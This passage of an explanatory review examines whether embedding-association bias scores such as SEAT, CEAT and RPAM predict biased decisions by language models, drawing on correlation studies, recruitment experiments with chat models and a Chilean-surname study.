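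Delobelle and colleagues call the negative correlations in their study expected, because a higher score on the biography task means more bias. But a higher d also means more bias, so a negative correlation would mean that models with stronger associations treated men and women more equally. They recommend Tan and Celis's version of SEAT because it correlates strongly with the task. If that correlation is negative, it is a reason to doubt this version.

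As further evidence that such measures predict behaviour weakly, Hodel and colleagues cite *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether biases in pretrained models transfer to later uses.

### Why the correlations are weak

A weak correlation doesn't prove that associations have no effect on behaviour. Noise in either measure is enough to hide a strong link. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements, then:

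observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of d × reliability of the task measure)

If the true correlation between effect size and model behavior were 0.8, and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would average 0.4. A study would need about 47 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Reliabilities that low are plausible. When *Mind Your Bias* reran the careers test on BERT, even the sign of the effect size changed. Delobelle and colleagues compared templates by scoring the same 20 sets of occupations with each one. "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" contain the same words, yet their scores were slightly negatively correlated when the researchers used BERT's special first token.

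A model's behaviour is also noisy. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature from 0.5 to 1.0, which makes its word choices more random, the share of negative continuations rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

A second cause is that the test and the task may concern different things. CEAT usually measures pleasantness, but three of the tasks in the study by Cao and colleagues concern toxicity, so they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones. The average of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and none fell. For gender and toxic continuations, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But with the new words, CEAT predicted less well how positive the continuations were. For race, that correlation fell from 0.67 to −0.18.

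Cao and colleagues correlated how much the scores varied between groups, without regard to which group did worse. So even the correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the model was toxic toward the groups that CEAT placed near toxic words. A model could associate women with toxic words but write more toxic text about men, and still count as evidence for the link.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 study with more closely matched word lists, taken from the tasks themselves. It found moderate to high correlations for coreference, but little or none for hate speech. Even in coreference, a WEAT score of 0 doesn't rule out bias, because vectors with that score still left a gap of about 0.1 in F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

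A bias measure can predict a model's behavior much better when it uses the same dataset as the task. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* also trained a classifier to detect gender in RoBERTa's vectors. How easily the classifier could do so explained up to 84% of the variation in coreference bias, far more than CEAT did, but the classifier used the same dataset as the coreference task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated one of the comparisons with the classifier on a different dataset, and the share of variation explained fell to 2.5%. SEAT has the same disadvantage because its templates nearly always differ from the task's text.

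Fine-tuning can also change the association. RoBERTa's CEAT score was 0.49 after pretraining, but 0.22 after fine-tuning on occupations and 0.35 after fine-tuning on coreference. A SEAT score from the pretrained model is therefore computed from different vectors than the fine-tuned model produces.

A model's behavior also depends on the final layer, which makes the decision. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* measured how closely errors on biographies followed the share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.32 after training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The CEAT effect size was 0.22 in both cases. Retraining only the balanced model's final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies, with its vectors frozen, raised the correlation to 0.70.

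The vectors were the same in the 0.32 and 0.70 systems, so no measure of those vectors could have distinguished the two. The vectors still matter, because they kept the information that the new final layer needed to become biased again.

### Evidence that associations do predict behaviour

The best agreement comes from RPAM, which uses probabilities rather than vectors. Hodel and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with RPAM scores from the same model. Using the same model for both avoids one problem with the studies above, in which the model often changed between the measurement and the task.

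But both numbers may simply reflect what the words mean. Most of the words aren't about social groups, and any competent model should rate a word like "rainbow" as more pleasant than "cancer". People's ratings correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers, so they predicted the model's behaviour better than RPAM did. RPAM and the human ratings correlated at 0.70. Removing what both share with the human ratings leaves a correlation of:

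(0.73 − 0.70 × 0.89) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.89²)) = 0.33

RPAM therefore seems to capture something specific to the model, but much less than 0.73 suggests. A test on social groups would be more informative, because what matters there is whether the model's answers differ from a fair person's.

Hodel and colleagues found similar agreement for sentences from film reviews. RPAM's positive or negative labels matched Mistral-7B's own with an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.93 for human labels and an expected 0.5 for guessing. For a version of GPT-2 already trained to classify such reviews, RPAM's labels and the human labels both scored 0.92.

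*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) gives a different reason to think that changes to a model can last. It trained models to be less biased on one or more tasks, replaced the final layer, and fine-tuned them on a new task with no further debiasing. It reports that this can reduce bias in the new task, across hate speech, toxicity, occupations and coreference. This supports the idea that something in the vectors carries over, but because the debiasing did not use an association score as its goal, it does not support the idea that d measures what carries over.

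### Where the vectors make the decision

How much an effect size tells us depends on what the system does with the vectors.

A search tool can use cosines directly to rank its results. For example, a recruiter's tool may turn a job advertisement and every CV into vectors, then rank the CVs by their cosine with the advertisement. Suppose that changing the name on a CV from "Adam" to "Latisha" lowers its cosine from 0.612 to 0.609. The applicant drops 40 places if 40 other CVs score between those values, but stays in the same place if none do.

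The effect size d ignores the scale of the cosines, so it can't show whether the differences between them are large enough to change a CV ranking. The sound way to test this is to swap the names on the CVs and compare the rankings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an audit by Wilson and Caliskan (2024) in which embedding-based CV search favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most.

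The case for whitening, which Ono and colleagues recommend, is also different for search. If a search tool ranks CVs by raw cosines, those cosines determine which candidates get seen, even if they reflect meaning poorly. A d computed after whitening would not describe the tool as it is used.

A classifier learns how much weight to give each direction in the sentence vectors, so it can ignore a gender association or rely heavily on it, depending on its training data. SEAT can detect an association that the classifier could use, but finding out whether the classifier does use it requires testing its decisions.

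In a chat model, the name's vector is an intermediate step in producing the reply, which also depends on many later calculations, the prompt and the model's training in how to answer. A large d is therefore a reason to test the model's answers, but it can't replace those tests.

### Two tests of chat models

The recruitment study in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* measured both associations and decisions. Six chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The prompt included the candidate's gender and a statement that no other background was available. The job postings used either competitive or cooperative language.

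Women averaged 7.53 for cooperative postings and 6.72 for competitive ones, a significant drop of 0.82 before rounding. Men's scores dropped by 0.26, which wasn't significant. The drop seems to match the large effect sizes from the separate embedding models, which placed competitive postings closer to male terms. Splitting the postings into titles and descriptions gives a different picture:

| Part of the posting | d in Gemma's embedding model | Drop in women's scores from the chat models |
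|---|---|---|
| Job title only | 1.42 | Not significant |
| Description only | 1.01 | 0.69 (significant) |

Titles had the larger effect size but no detectable influence on the recommendations. Qwen3's embedding model also gave a large effect for titles, 1.45. One likely reason is that d measures how cleanly the titles separate into two groups, not how much a title affects a decision. The embedding models may also differ from the chat models, as the paper warns.

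The same postings had different effects when the models played job seekers instead of recruiters. Personas described as women rated their interest in competitive and cooperative jobs almost equally, at 8.35 and 8.47. The effect size comes only from the postings, so it is the same for both roles and can't predict this difference.

The results for race also show that a chat model's behaviour can go against a common association. When postings stressed diversity and equal opportunity, White candidates received the lowest average score (7.16), while the other three groups scored between 8.26 and 8.45. In many SEAT tests, models associate European American names with pleasant words, which would lead a reader to expect the opposite order. The study didn't calculate effect sizes for race, so it can't show whether these models have that association.

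*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found strong associations that had almost no effect on decisions. The study used Chilean surnames that suggest high social status, along with common surnames and rare ones. It measured association by asking eight recent chat models to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for each surname. It measured decisions by asking the models to score applications for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing the surname on each application but keeping the evidence the same.

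Here are the differences between elite and common surnames for four of the models:

| Model | Difference in high-status points | Difference in decision, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 |

Rarity doesn't explain the associations, because elite surnames also scored higher than rare ones in all eight models. For five models, the study ruled out a decision effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. This is stronger evidence against such an effect than a non-significant result, which might only mean the sample was too small.

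Across the eight models, association and decision effects correlated at 0.20, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The models with the strongest associations had near-zero decision effects, which is much better evidence than the correlation that a model can encode a stereotype without showing it in its decisions.

The two studies may disagree because the models had different amounts of information about each candidate. The Chilean applications included four kinds of relevant evidence, while the recruitment prompts gave little besides gender or race. A model may rely on an association only when it has little other information. The studies also differ in their models and social groups, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as adding qualifications to the recruitment prompts one at a time. The Chilean study also measured associations through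 prompts, so it doesn't show how well cosine similarities would have predicted the models' behavior.

### Other languages

There is very little evidence on this question outside English. *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* (2023), a survey, found that much more research measured the model itself than its behaviour in tasks, and that most studies covered a single language.

The Spanish experiments by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues remain the main direct test, and they show why such work is difficult. Nearly all the nouns for science and the arts in the Spanish word lists were grammatically feminine, so the researchers replaced them with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". They couldn't use the coreference task, which had shown the clearest link in English, because the gender of a Spanish noun often reveals the answer.

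The Spanish results also had fewer data points, and most of them clustered because the association was hard to strengthen or weaken. A narrow range of d lowers the correlation even when the link is real. The detector was better at identifying hate speech against women than other hate speech, so there was no disadvantage to women that a stereotype could explain. The lack of a positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that associations don't matter in Spanish.

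Other multilingual work covers only part of the question. Delobelle and colleagues included mBERT but tested it on English biographies. Levy and colleagues compared sentiment judgements in five languages without measuring associations in the vectors. Abdullah X used names with a local meaning, but in only one country, and did not examine vectors. No one appears to have calculated SEAT effect sizes for a multilingual model in several languages and then measured how the same model treats people in those languages.

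Such a study would need only one model. It could take 50 names per language and correlate each name's association score s(w) with the model's average decision for that name. The scores should come from the fine-tuned model that makes the decisions, and the career words should resemble those in the task. The names would need to be matched for frequency and origin, because otherwise a rare name could score low on both measures for reasons unrelated to gender.

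A correlation between names would not establish causation. To test for it, the researcher could weaken the association in one language, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did with static vectors, and repeat the decisions in every language. If Spanish decisions became fairer only when the Spanish association was weakened, that would be much stronger evidence of a causal link than any correlation so far. If decisions changed in all the languages at once, the result would be harder to interpret, because further training can alter a model's decisions in ways unrelated to the association.
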